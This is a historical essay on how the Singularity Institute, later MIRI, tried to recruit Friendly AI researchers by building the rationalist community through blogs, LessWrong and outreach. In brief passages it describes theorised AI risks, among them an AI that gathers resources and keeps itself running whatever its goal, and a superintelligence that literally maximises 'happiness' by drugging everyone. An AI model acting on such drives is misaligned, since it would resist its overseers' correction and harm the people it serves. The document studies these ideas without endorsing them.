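# Building the Rationalist Community to Recruit a Friendly AI Research Team

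## The Singularity Institute and its shortage of people, 2000–2006

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small American charity that set out to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than any human and would benefit people. From about 2006 to 2012, it spent most of its effort on blogs, conferences and residential programmes, many of them about how to think clearly. Its leaders hoped to find researchers and donors among the people these attracted, who grew into the rationalist community, a network of readers, local meetups and organisations unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. The Institute adopted this indirect approach after several years of asking for help directly.

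According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for his work. Yudkowsky had no doctorate and worked outside universities. The charity's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI's *2013 in Review* says that until 2004 the organisation was "just Eliezer Yudkowsky", doing early research.

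### Friendly AI, seed AI and the intelligence explosion

The plan rested on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 and called an "intelligence explosion". As Yudkowsky explains on his website, a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to become smarter, which would make it better at rewriting itself. If each round of improvement makes the next one easier, the system could pass from below human ability to far above it in a short time, and its makers might not get a second chance to correct it. The plan assumed that improvement would compound in this way. Robin Hanson, an economist who had started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, disputed Yudkowsky's version of the idea in a long online debate in 2008, and in 2013 Yudkowsky still classed the growth rates involved as an open problem.

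A seed AI is the program that would start the process. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described it as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, and then to use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. (The "Singularity" is the creation of an intelligence greater than human.) His closest example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had come up with things no human had done in game-playing and chip design. The programmers would therefore only have to write a program good enough to take over its own development, rather than a superhuman mind.

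Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a self-improving AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. Keeping them good is difficult because a system that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite its goals. The Institute did not think a list of rules would solve this. In 2004 it planned a website called 3 Laws Unsafe, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*, to criticise the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could improve morally as people can. In a question-and-answer piece for the Institute's first bulletin, he argued that anyone who can recognise Gandhi as an ideal already shares a moral frame of reference with him, only with less in it, and that an AI sharing that frame could develop morally as far as Gandhi, or further.

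The project originally aimed to build AI quickly, not to protect people from it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, as the most likely cause of human extinction, and AI as the way to prevent it. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before a nanotechnological war could break out. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

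By May 2004 the Institute had made the new view its policy. Emerson (2004) reported in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, the bulletin that carried the Gandhi answer, that the Institute would start no project with a major potential for existential risk (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone. This policy changed the kind of recruit the Institute needed. Programmers alone could not start the project, because someone first had to finish a theory of Friendliness, and far fewer people might be able to help with that.

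### Why a small team

Yudkowsky at first wanted many people to help build AI. His 2000 plan called for an open-source core that volunteers around the world would improve, and then for an industry built on top of it. He thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He expected the work itself to attract people, writing that "every true hacker" wants to code an AI and save the world.

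Yudkowsky dropped this idea within months of founding the Institute. In a note added to the plan, he replaced the industry with a private research team, because a better understanding of seed AI might let a group build one with fewer resources than he had supposed. In a July 2001 mailing-list reply, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, he gave three reasons against open source. First, it works best for things that programmers already understand well, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. Second, an open-source project is hard to get going without running code that does something impressive, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. Third, open source suits a scattered, loosely coordinated group, whereas an AI in its early phases would probably need "a very tightly knit team".

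In a thread that Corwin (2005) brought to the Institute's main mailing list, Michael Wilson doubted that even a large team of programmers would be of much use. He thought the design would be extremely hard to explain and would not break into modules that people could work on alone. He quoted an engineer's remark that truly innovative software nearly always comes from "a single mad genius".

The goal in *The Plan to Singularity* was the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. On that view, one success was enough, so the Institute did not need to match the rest of the field in staff or funding as long as it had the right few people and succeeded first.

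Bill Hibbard, an early critic, did not believe the Institute's claim that a handful of people could build a seed AI. In *SIAI critique* (2003) he predicted that wealthy organisations would operate such AIs, and that only regulation could make those organisations build them safely. Large companies went on to build the most powerful systems, so his forecast has held up better than the Institute's. The Institute also made little progress towards building a seed AI itself. It launched Flare, a programming language for the purpose, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. It had a design on paper, which Emerson called "close to completion" in 2004. The design grew out of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), which divides the mind into five layers, from code up to deliberation. MIRI's later list of its Friendly AI research from 2000 to 2012 included papers, a workshop and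 work not yet written up, but no seed AI.

### The first appeals

Yudkowsky looked for his team on the mailing lists about the far future where he already spent his time. In 1999 he launched one for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), gave priority to attracting "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers" over enthusiasts with plenty of spare time and no money. These early notices were immodest. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", and asked readers to tell their friends, and their friends to tell theirs.

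SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was the most important list for recruitment. It opened in February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI, existential risk and related subjects. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a moderated "topic focus" list whose members preferred advanced questions to going over the basics again. It still reached some useful people. Wilson (2003), the founder of a small software company, wrote in *JOIN: Norm Wilson* that he had come across the Singularity by clicking on a Yahoo link labelled "What is the meaning of life?". He read the archives on and off for several years and was impressed by the *Levels of Organization* paper before offering help in his own field.

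In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". His essay "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", from the same year, described the programmers he wanted; the blogger jefftk (2017) reproduced parts of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*. Yudkowsky expected the core of the team to be geniuses, but thought there might also be "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses" if some tasks could be separated from the deep problems of AI. He warned that competition for those slots would be very tight. For these jobs he wanted programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output", and thought some knowledge of cognitive science would help. He thought the team would probably work in Java.

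Yudkowsky gave little weight to formal training. He was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", though he allowed that having one need not disqualify someone forever. He had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He thought the people he would end up hiring did not need it, because anyone with a sharp sense of the ethics involved could work out most of it from a hint.

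This made some sense on the Institute's own premises, since if a mistake could end the human race, hiring a careless colleague is worse than leaving the position unfilled. But the essay also turned away people the Institute could have used. Some readers admitted years later that it had discouraged them from thinking they could help at all, even in non-programming jobs. It also left a poor impression on the profession whose degrees it mocked. A machine learning researcher whom jefftk spoke to in 2017 thought it was clearly the work of a crank, and held it against everything connected with Yudkowsky, though one reaction fourteen years later is weak evidence of how AI researchers received the essay in 2003. When asked about the essay, Yudkowsky skimmed the page and compared it to an old scientific paper whose conclusions one would no longer put that way, but he did not retract it.

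The search continued regardless. In a May 2004 bulletin, Emerson called it "a top priority" and asked for Singularitarians with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science, so candidates had to share the cause before applying. The development team then had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

### Money, and the turn to outreach

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected to begin with grants from private foundations and later to rely mainly on donations from Silicon Valley millionaires, since charities typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. He imagined one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff after finding a major sponsor.

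For some years the Institute's major sponsors were Yudkowsky's co-founders, the Atkinses. The Institute could take tax-deductible gifts from April 2001, but the Atkinses still covered its main expense, a research fellowship that gave Yudkowsky $24,000 a year and rent-free housing on their property. In November 2002 financial trouble forced them to stop. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that an earlier donor had covered the next four months and that he would need about $32,000 a year to stay where he was. If nobody came forward, he would live on his savings and then find a job that left him enough energy for some of the work, an outcome he said he would regard as failure. By then he had little hope of support from the big foundations. He wrote that their interests were too narrow and their funding cycles too slow, and that they were run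 by committees whose members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other".

The fellowship barely survived. *SIAI Fundraising*, which reviews the Institute's tax forms, reports that the grants listed for 2002, 2003 and 2004 all went to Yudkowsky. In the spring of 2004 the Institute was trying to raise $10,000 in matching pledges towards what it called a subsistence salary for him, and had $2,000 so far. Emerson listed everyone who had given in March and April. One-off gifts came to $8,600, of which $7,000 came from one supporter, Edwin Evans. Five people had signed up to give a combined $280 a month.

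Tyler Emerson, who wrote that bulletin, had become executive director in March 2004, and the Institute began to grow under him. Michael Anissimov followed in April as advocacy director. Neither man was hired to do research. Emerson's job was to raise money, manage the Institute and build a larger community that could supply what Friendly AI needed. Volunteers met every Sunday in an online chat room. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it was among the people Yudkowsky had always hoped would fund it.

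Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, offered to match donations up to $100,000 in a drive that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and donors met the full amount. Thiel joined the board of advisors that February. In a note to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson attributed Thiel's interest partly to the Institute's vision and especially to Yudkowsky's work. Emerson had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, Yudkowsky's writing and ideas had helped attract the Institute's biggest donor to date. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and became a major donor from 2010, gave a similar reason. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he called pointing out the problem of Friendly AI the Institute's most important contribution "by far", and said that it was the first group to bring the problem to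 his attention.

By 2006, according to MIRI, the Institute was putting most of its effort into outreach rather than research, and it continued to do so until early 2013. The people who ran it for most of those years took up their posts after 2006. Michael Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012. Anna Salamon recruited the visiting fellows who came to live and work with the staff. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November.

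Thiel's money had eased the shortage of funds but not the shortage of researchers. In the summer of 2006 Yudkowsky had three collaborators on the theory of Friendly AI, Marcello Herreshoff, Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay, and the last two worked with him for that summer only. Hay was among the volunteers Emerson thanked in 2004, so the Institute's early circle had produced at least one person able to do the work. There may have been very few others to find, or they may have been put off by a moderated list for initiates, an essay meant to frighten people and a salary of $24,000. Nobody at the Institute ran a gentler appeal alongside to find out. Yudkowsky already had another way to reach them in mind. In his April 2003 message asking for bright programmers, he also said he hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality, which might catch their attention.

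## The argument for creating rationalists first

The book on rationality that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003 began as a long series of blog posts, many of them written for Overcoming Bias. On 9 February 2009, shortly before LessWrong opened as a separate site, he told Overcoming Bias readers how he hoped the posts would help Friendly AI. He would "First, produce rationalists", and then try to recruit some of them. By rationalists he meant people who could "shut up and multiply", or estimate how much good an action would do and accept the answer even when it felt wrong. He wrote that he had spent years trying to launch a movement around the Singularity itself, but it "just wasn't getting traction".

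### From handing out flyers to running an AI

Yudkowsky laid the plan out backwards, starting from the result and asking what had to happen before it:

1. Someone runs a Friendly AI, which they may do only after they finish coding and teaching it.
2. Before anyone codes it, theorists work out the theory.
3. Before that, the Institute recruits the theorists.
4. Recruitment needs mathematically able people who have understood "cognitive naturalism on a deep gut level", and a regular flow of money to pay them.
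5. To get the people and the money, the project needs public traction, and handing out flyers might help with that.

Cognitive naturalism is the view that a mind consists of parts that are not mental and that obey ordinary physical laws. Yudkowsky thought that people who didn't hold this view were unlikely to understand thinking well enough to build a mind. Essays about how minds work therefore served partly to train future theorists, as well as to attract attention.

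Yudkowsky described the theory in an interview that the mathematician John Baez published in 2011. He wanted to know how an AI could rewrite itself and be sure of keeping its goals. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle. If a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods, so a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that relied on such a system would have no obvious grounds for trusting a rewritten version of itself. Working on this problem takes serious mathematical training, and the Institute had very few people with it.

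Several readers thought the steps were in the wrong order. One of them, Kennaway, wrote that finishing the theory before writing any code had "no chance of producing any sort of AI", because so much theorising about general intelligence had yielded so little. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of researchers had already tried writing something to see if it worked, without getting human-level intelligence. Kennaway answered that the failure of one method did not mean the opposite method would succeed. Kennaway has turned out to be closer to the truth about how capable AI would arrive, since companies built today's systems largely by experiment and without a finished theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky's case was better on safety, and another reader who defended experiment granted that it was no way to write a safely self-modifying AI.

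The last step worried people too, and no step in the chain allowed for outside checks. In the LessWrong thread *John Baez interviews Eliezer*, a reader noticed that the Institute apparently meant to run the AI itself, and asked how anyone could guarantee it was friendly if there was even a small chance that the people running it were dishonest.

The plan also required six things to go right before anyone could run the AI: traction, able readers, funding, successful recruitment, a finished theory and working code. If each had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones were in place, the chance of all six would be only about one in four. Yudkowsky had a partial answer, because he saw "many potentially useful paths" leading from the blogs. If the AI project failed, the readers might still reason better than before.

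The essays were the first step, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had four reasons to think they would help. The essays would teach people the steps they needed to follow the argument about AI, and would attract better reasoners than talk of the future did. They would also make donors more responsive to very large stakes, and they might reach someone more gifted than Yudkowsky.

### Teaching the missing steps

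The Institute usually blamed the failure of its early appeals on inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants to reach. Yudkowsky told Baez that a project to save the world with AI would lose out to a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" until its audience knew about scope insensitivity (people care little more about a large number of victims than about a small one), the affect heuristic (people judge by how something makes them feel) and marginal expected utility (the good that a little more effort is likely to do). After a few years of "beating my head against the wall", he had gone back to explain these basics. He thought it was working, because the Institute was growing faster and attracting more interesting people.

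A good example of the problem he described appears in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where the science writer John Horgan recalled that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky "didn't go well". Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines with a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, and found both preposterous.

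MIRI had similar trouble in 2013. Its staff tried several ways of presenting superintelligence at networking events and got almost nothing from them. They also gave talks to a total of about 145 people at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies, and knew of no donations or new helpers that resulted. Talks to about 50 people at a summit on effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good) did bring in donations. MIRI credited the shorter inferential distance. But people who go to a summit about doing good are also more likely to give to charity, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

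Missing steps may not have been the whole obstacle, since some people who had taken them still disagreed with the conclusion. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued against the claim that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably destroy humanity. He had "at least skimmed" everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still could not find a clear logical argument for the claim. Yudkowsky could fairly have objected that skimming was not enough. But if someone in the field can go through that much material without finding the central argument, part of the fault may lie in how the Institute presented it.

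The preparatory lessons could also put people off. Yudkowsky opened his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, by discussing common reasoning errors. One was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable as it gains details, even though each detail makes it less probable. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called this "a ridiculous example", arguing that plausible does not mean probable. A sceptic could therefore get stuck on probability before reaching the subject of AI.

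Some people, however, needed no lessons. One supporter recalled "simply stumbling upon" the Institute's website in 2005 and then getting involved. In the thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, two LessWrong readers found Yudkowsky's short answers to Baez more convincing than his earlier writing on AI. But they had already read the earlier writing, so their reaction can't show whether the short answers would have been convincing on their own.

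### An audience that wanted to reason well

In his review of 2013 for MIRI, Muehlhauser put more weight on the audience. He wrote that the early appeals had selected people for "interest in future technology" rather than for being "able to reason well". When Yudkowsky gave this audience basic arguments, the replies were like "the output of a free association task". These arguments included the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not fix its goals, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. The essays on rationality and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments, selected instead for "interest in improving one's reasoning". In Muehlhauser's experience, these readers were more likely to do something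 useful once they heard the case about AI.

The filter argument involves a trade-off between reaching more able people and reaching people who are more likely to work on AI. The number of good recruits depends on the size of the audience, the share of it with the right abilities and the share of those people who take up the cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 futurists include 50 people able to do the work, and that 40 per cent of those want to. That gives 20 recruits. If 1,000 readers interested in rationality include 200 able people but only 10 per cent of them decide to work on AI, that also gives 20 recruits, but only after the Institute has spent years writing about rationality. The indirect route is better only if the second audience is much larger or much more able, or if enough of its able members decide to work on AI.

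Wanting to reason better also doesn't make someone good at it, let alone good at mathematical logic. Step 4 of the chain needed mathematicians.

Muehlhauser had some evidence for the plan. When people first donated or did research that helped MIRI, he usually asked how they had become involved, going back to their first contact with its ideas. By the end of 2013 the most common answer was the Harry Potter novel, followed by the Sequences, Yudkowsky's linked essays from 2006 to 2009. This supports the plan, since both were indirect outreach. But he asked only people who had already helped, and gave no figures for how many had read each work and done nothing. A very popular novel could top such a list even if few of its readers went on to help. He also warned that MIRI was still collecting data that might overturn his conclusions.

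In a 2013 online exchange, a defender of the strategy who had looked through the Institute's board minutes granted that the direct route of writing about AI had brought in many useful people, "but not enough of them". Among those he named was Edwin Evans, who gave most of the money in the 2004 spring appeal.

The two approaches also differed in presentation and reach. The early appeals went out on small mailing lists, along with a recruitment page meant to scare people away. The later essays were easier to read and appeared on a public blog. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the presentation, the Institute would have needed a direct appeal of similar quality and reach. The closest example was *Superintelligence*, a scholarly book about the danger itself that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. A wave of interest followed, which suggests that a direct argument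 could find an audience if a respected author made it well.

### Donors, and the size of the stakes

Yudkowsky's academic work from this period had the same theme. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter for a volume that Bostrom co-edited, discussed how errors of judgement could distort people's view of global threats. If such errors keep people from funding work on those threats, correcting them should lead more people to donate.

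Yudkowsky's own advice on fundraising is in tension with this argument. In *Rationality*, an essay about the interest that many causes share in clear thinking, he recalled an organisation's incoming president comparing two pitches to rich people. The organisation had little luck telling them "This is the best thing you can do", while the X-Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology, had great success with "Here is a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky found this persuasive. He thought the human brain couldn't grasp large stakes, and that calling a project the best added little motivation but required much more proof. If he is right, a good project and a good pitch may raise more money for a charity than years of teaching donors to reason about large stakes.

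The examples of the Institute's two best-known donors give the claim little support. Peter Thiel was giving before Overcoming Bias existed, and Jaan Tallinn, who came later, valued the Institute mainly for pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. One commenter on the February 2009 post argued that Yudkowsky needed only one billionaire, had probably already done enough to get one, and should go back to research.

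Baez shows another weakness in the claim, because he understood the argument about stakes well. He had been interested in AI and the Singularity since about 1980 and had read most of the material that the Institute's supporters recommended. In their interview, Yudkowsky argued that even slightly improving humanity's chance of surviving AI mattered more than greatly increasing the number of species that survive the century. Baez replied "Ably argued!" but did not join. In *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* he explained that he had already given up his old research, and that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense" and in favour of something new that used his mathematics. But he said he might choose a high chance of doing a little good over a tiny chance of doing enormous good.

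A reader told Baez that this was confused, citing a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, and nobody can be risk-averse about that quantity itself. Baez answered that the theorem assumes a known set of options that the chooser can rank, and that people changing careers do not have one. The theorem also does not specify what a person should value, so someone can choose consistently without caring a billion times more about a billion times as many lives. Baez was therefore not making an obvious error that an essay on bias could correct.

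He wasn't alone. Another reader in the thread had written to a number of well-known people about AI risk and charity, and reported that most accepted the arguments and then ignored them. Several recommended Médecins Sans Frontières instead. The survey was informal, and the reader had permission to publish only a few of the replies, but it suggests that getting people to agree was easier than getting them to help.

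### A more gifted successor

Yudkowsky's most personal reason for writing was that he might not be good enough to solve the problem himself. In *The Level Above Mine* he measured himself against E. T. Jaynes, whose book on probability had given him a sense of "terrifying swift perfection", and admitted that he had mastered nothing so well. He once asked his colleague Marcello Herreshoff to name someone who seemed substantially more naturally intelligent than him, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky was disappointed, partly because Conway was too old and famous to recruit. But he thought a "young proto-Conway" who learned the basics might quickly solve problems that had troubled him for years. He said a major reason for writing was "the vision of some younger mind reading these words and zipping off past me".

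He also admitted to Baez that he knew practically no advanced mathematics by a real mathematician's standard, and that he had seen Herreshoff prove in 30 seconds something he had failed to prove in an hour. He believed his gift was for seeing which results were true and worth proving, which he guessed was 95 per cent of the difficulty. The ideal recruit would have both this gift and Herreshoff's skill at proofs.

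He didn't expect to find this person among those already trying to build general AI. In a follow-up essay he described them as "ordinary", roughly on a level with above-average scientists, and well below John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, or Peter Norvig, Google's research director. He thought the field attracted people who didn't understand how hard the problem was, because the best minds did understand and worked on something else. At a conference lunch, he sat with the head of a corporate general AI project and discovered that the man was a creationist. He also wrote about a pleasant person who was eager to start work on Friendly AI, and the trouble he had explaining to him that "he didn't have a hope".

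Writing for the public made some sense when the bar for recruits was so high. Nobody knew where the right person was, an essay could easily reach thousands of strangers, and one exceptional reader would justify the whole effort. But the claim that public writing would find that person is almost impossible to refute, because a single reader would be enough and could always turn up later.

It also depends on somebody recognising the successor, and readers questioned whether Yudkowsky could. One suggested that he might simply give the highest ratings to people who were good at his own kind of thinking. Another listed thinkers, including Thomas Bayes, whose religious or political views might have counted against them. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the field, but he exempted people who spoke "fluent Bayesian", meaning that they reasoned easily in terms of probability and evidence. That test favours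 people who have read the same books, and a brilliant engineer with no interest in them might fail it.

By Yudkowsky's later account, the search failed. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, he wrote that he had tried very hard to replace himself. His test for a peer was the ability to write the same document from scratch without prompting, and apparently nobody had done so. He allowed that some people might have had the knowledge but not the ability to write it up. The test is a strange one given his original hope, since a young Conway might well have surpassed him in mathematics without ever wanting to write that list.

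### Letting most of them go

Yudkowsky accepted that most of the rationalists he created would never work on AI. "You can't capture all the value you create", he wrote in *Rationality*, adding that trying to could do harm. He argued that many causes, from atheism to marijuana legalisation, need supporters who can face an uncomfortable truth. If each cause puts some effort into teaching this general skill, without trying to keep everyone it teaches, it will lose some people to the others and gain some in return. The causes could also send their supporters to one shared set of teaching materials.

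He also doubted that the causes were competing for a fixed supply of money. People keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of spending, so hearing about a second good cause may lead them to give more in total. Combining small groups would also make each less lonely and give it a better chance of "finding ten of us in any given city". If a group took recruits from the common pool and gave nothing back, he proposed that the shared materials stop mentioning its project.

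The exchange works only if other causes join in and enough people move towards AI to justify the effort. Otherwise the Institute is funding a public service from a very small budget. It did act on the principle in 2013, when, according to MIRI, its researcher Carl Shulman gave research help and career advice to the Centre for Effective Altruism, with measurable effects on the money and attention going to long-term causes, including AI.

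### The ban on talking about AI

When LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky asked users not to discuss Friendly AI or the Singularity for two months. LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records that the ban ran until the end of April 2009. Users called the forbidden subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

One reason for putting rationality first was that Overcoming Bias had given the Singularity too much space in the previous couple of months and rationality too little, according to the summary in *Seq Rerun And Say No More Of It*. Yudkowsky blamed himself, saying he had been getting out things that had built up in his head for years. He also wanted a general audience, and feared that a forum about AI would narrow until it disappeared. But some readers had come for AI, including one who had been reading for two months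 and begged him to bring the AI posts back.

His other reason was that Friendly AI seemed to drain people's enthusiasm for everything else. He compared a lawyer who spends an hour in a soup kitchen with one who works that hour at the firm and donates enough to hire five people. The donation feeds more people, but the lawyer who turns up in person is more likely to stay involved and give real money later. Friendly AI research had no such work for outsiders, who could only pay for it. The cause of rationality had plenty of small jobs, such as organising events, writing letters to newspapers or handing out leaflets on campus. Yudkowsky's impression, for which he offered no figures, was that the thought of building the AI made all this preliminary work seem dull, even though someone who thought a leaflet might help both causes should logically have been keener to hand it out.

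Yudkowsky knew that readers might distrust lessons in clear thinking from someone who also wanted to recruit them. He wrote that one has to pursue an ulterior motive "with a pure heart", which meant caring about the rationalist community for its own sake and being willing to leave many of its members unrecruited. Nominull3, in *All of Nominull3's Comments + Replies*, thought this was mathematically impossible, because a person can maximise only one thing and any choice that takes account of a second goal will serve the first less fully. Yudkowsky replied by asking Nominull3 to imagine agents who were not perfect reasoners. He seems to have meant that people who keep a hidden goal in mind do worse at both that goal and their stated one, because they slant their work and others notice. A writer who forgets about recruitment while writing about rationality may therefore recruit more people.

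That reply works for the writing of any single essay, but less well for choosing what to write about or deciding who has learned the lesson. Yudkowsky believed that it took more rationality than usual to see the case for his cause. Someone who believes this will be tempted, even after a two-month silence, to treat agreement about AI as a sign that the teaching has succeeded and disagreement as a sign that it has failed.

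Another reader wanted a more lasting remedy and argued that LessWrong should separate from the Institute, because the site's mission of refining human rationality was strong enough to stand alone. Yudkowsky's post had proposed a milder arrangement in which Friendly AI would be one cause among several on the site, and users would vote down anyone, himself included, who kept steering conversations towards a favourite project. This required other causes to join the site. A reader who replied to the call for separation pointed out that LessWrong's individual members had all sorts of interests, but the Singularity Institute was the only organised cause there.

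## Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and their readers, 2006–2013

Yudkowsky published most of these essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Hanson later explained that tenure at George Mason University had left him free to blog. At about the same time, he became a research associate of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. FHI lent its name to the blog, though Overcoming Bias had a disclaimer that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed the views on it.

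In his opening post, Hanson wrote that people lean towards overconfidence and wishful thinking, and towards believing that they have already corrected for these biases. He proposed spending "a bit less effort on each specific topic" and a bit more on how to be less biased in general. The post did not mention AI. Anyone could comment on the blog, but people who wanted to post had to send him an essay first. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom, his FHI colleague Anders Sandberg, Carl Shulman and several academic economists and philosophers among the early contributors. A few dozen people wrote for Overcoming Bias, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to its *About* page.

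People already interested in the far future could see who was behind Overcoming Bias. Within days, a personal blog announced its launch under the headline *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006). (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits.) *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) singled out Overcoming Bias among FHI's early outreach. Yudkowsky now wrote alongside academics on a site with Oxford's name on it, and readers noticed. In October 2008, the blogger nameandnature recommended the site to friends as the blog of "Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute".

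### An essay a day

Yudkowsky (2008) suspected that he could write faster if he made himself publish every day, and he called the experiment "a smashing success". He kept it up from August 2007 to May 2009, when the blog was getting about a quarter of a million pageviews a month. One keen reader could account for dozens of those pageviews, but his supporters still took the figure seriously. When a commenter on his post *What I Think, If Not Why* complained about the lack of visible progress since 2004, someone replied by citing the blog's traffic.

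Some readers followed Yudkowsky from the SL4 mailing list. One of them recalled in *My recollection of how this all got started* that many people on the list were convinced AI would be dangerous but were "too stupid to help", mainly because they did not know how to think well. Yudkowsky once became so frustrated with this member's attempts at basic probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

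Bayes' theorem shows how much one should change one's mind when new evidence arrives. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 107 who test positive, only 8, or about 7 per cent, are ill. Someone who forgets how rare the disease is will guess far higher. Yudkowsky treated this calculation as the standard for all reasoning from evidence, including about one-time events such as the arrival of superintelligent AI.

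The Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI safe, keeps a full list of the Sequences. Four of them formed the core:

- "Map and Territory" treats a belief as a map of the world, which is useful only if it tells its owner what to expect.
- "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" warns against explanations that would fit any outcome equally well.
- "How to Actually Change Your Mind" covers politics, group loyalty and the habit of finding reasons for what one already believes.
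- "Reductionism" argues that minds and other complex things consist entirely of simpler parts.

Other series dealt with evolution, the meanings of words, quantum physics, morality, what a good future would be like, and Yudkowsky's own early mistakes. Yudkowsky used the physics essays to argue that a careful reasoner could see that one interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct before physicists agreed on it. His AI project needed people who could do this, since its builders might have no second chance to learn from experiment.

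The essays relied partly on the social psychology of the time, including research on priming, in which a passing word or image is supposed to change how people behave. Other researchers later repeated the experiments and could not reproduce many of the findings.

### From ordinary excuses to the goals of an AI

One line of argument, which Yudkowsky spread over about a year, shows how the essays prepared readers for his views on AI. It starts in "The Bottom Line" with an everyday fault, writing down a conclusion first and then looking for arguments to put above it. However good the arguments are, they don't make the conclusion any more likely to be true, because the writer would have found arguments for the opposite conclusion too.

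He then applied this to biology. In the mid-twentieth century, some biologists expected animals to limit their own breeding so that the group would not run out of food. They had picked the solution that a considerate human would like, while believing they had worked out what evolution would do. When an experimenter bred beetles by selecting groups with small populations, the resulting populations were small because the beetles ate one another's eggs and young, not because they limited their breeding.

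Yudkowsky then turned to AI. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and an AI with such a rule tries to bring about the outcome with the highest score. Yudkowsky often met people who thought they had found a simple rule that would make a superintelligence safe, such as "maximise happiness". He thought they were making the biologists' mistake. When they pictured the result, they drew on their whole sense of right and wrong to fill in the details, and so imagined friends and good health. An AI with only the stated rule might put everyone permanently on a drug.

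He had planned to publish this argument on 1 November 2007, but he told readers in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that it had needed more than a month of extra background posts. It appeared on 6 December in *Fake Utility Functions*. He concluded that people should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits, and that adding exceptions wouldn't help because the list would never end. He still told readers they were not ready to discuss Friendly AI itself.

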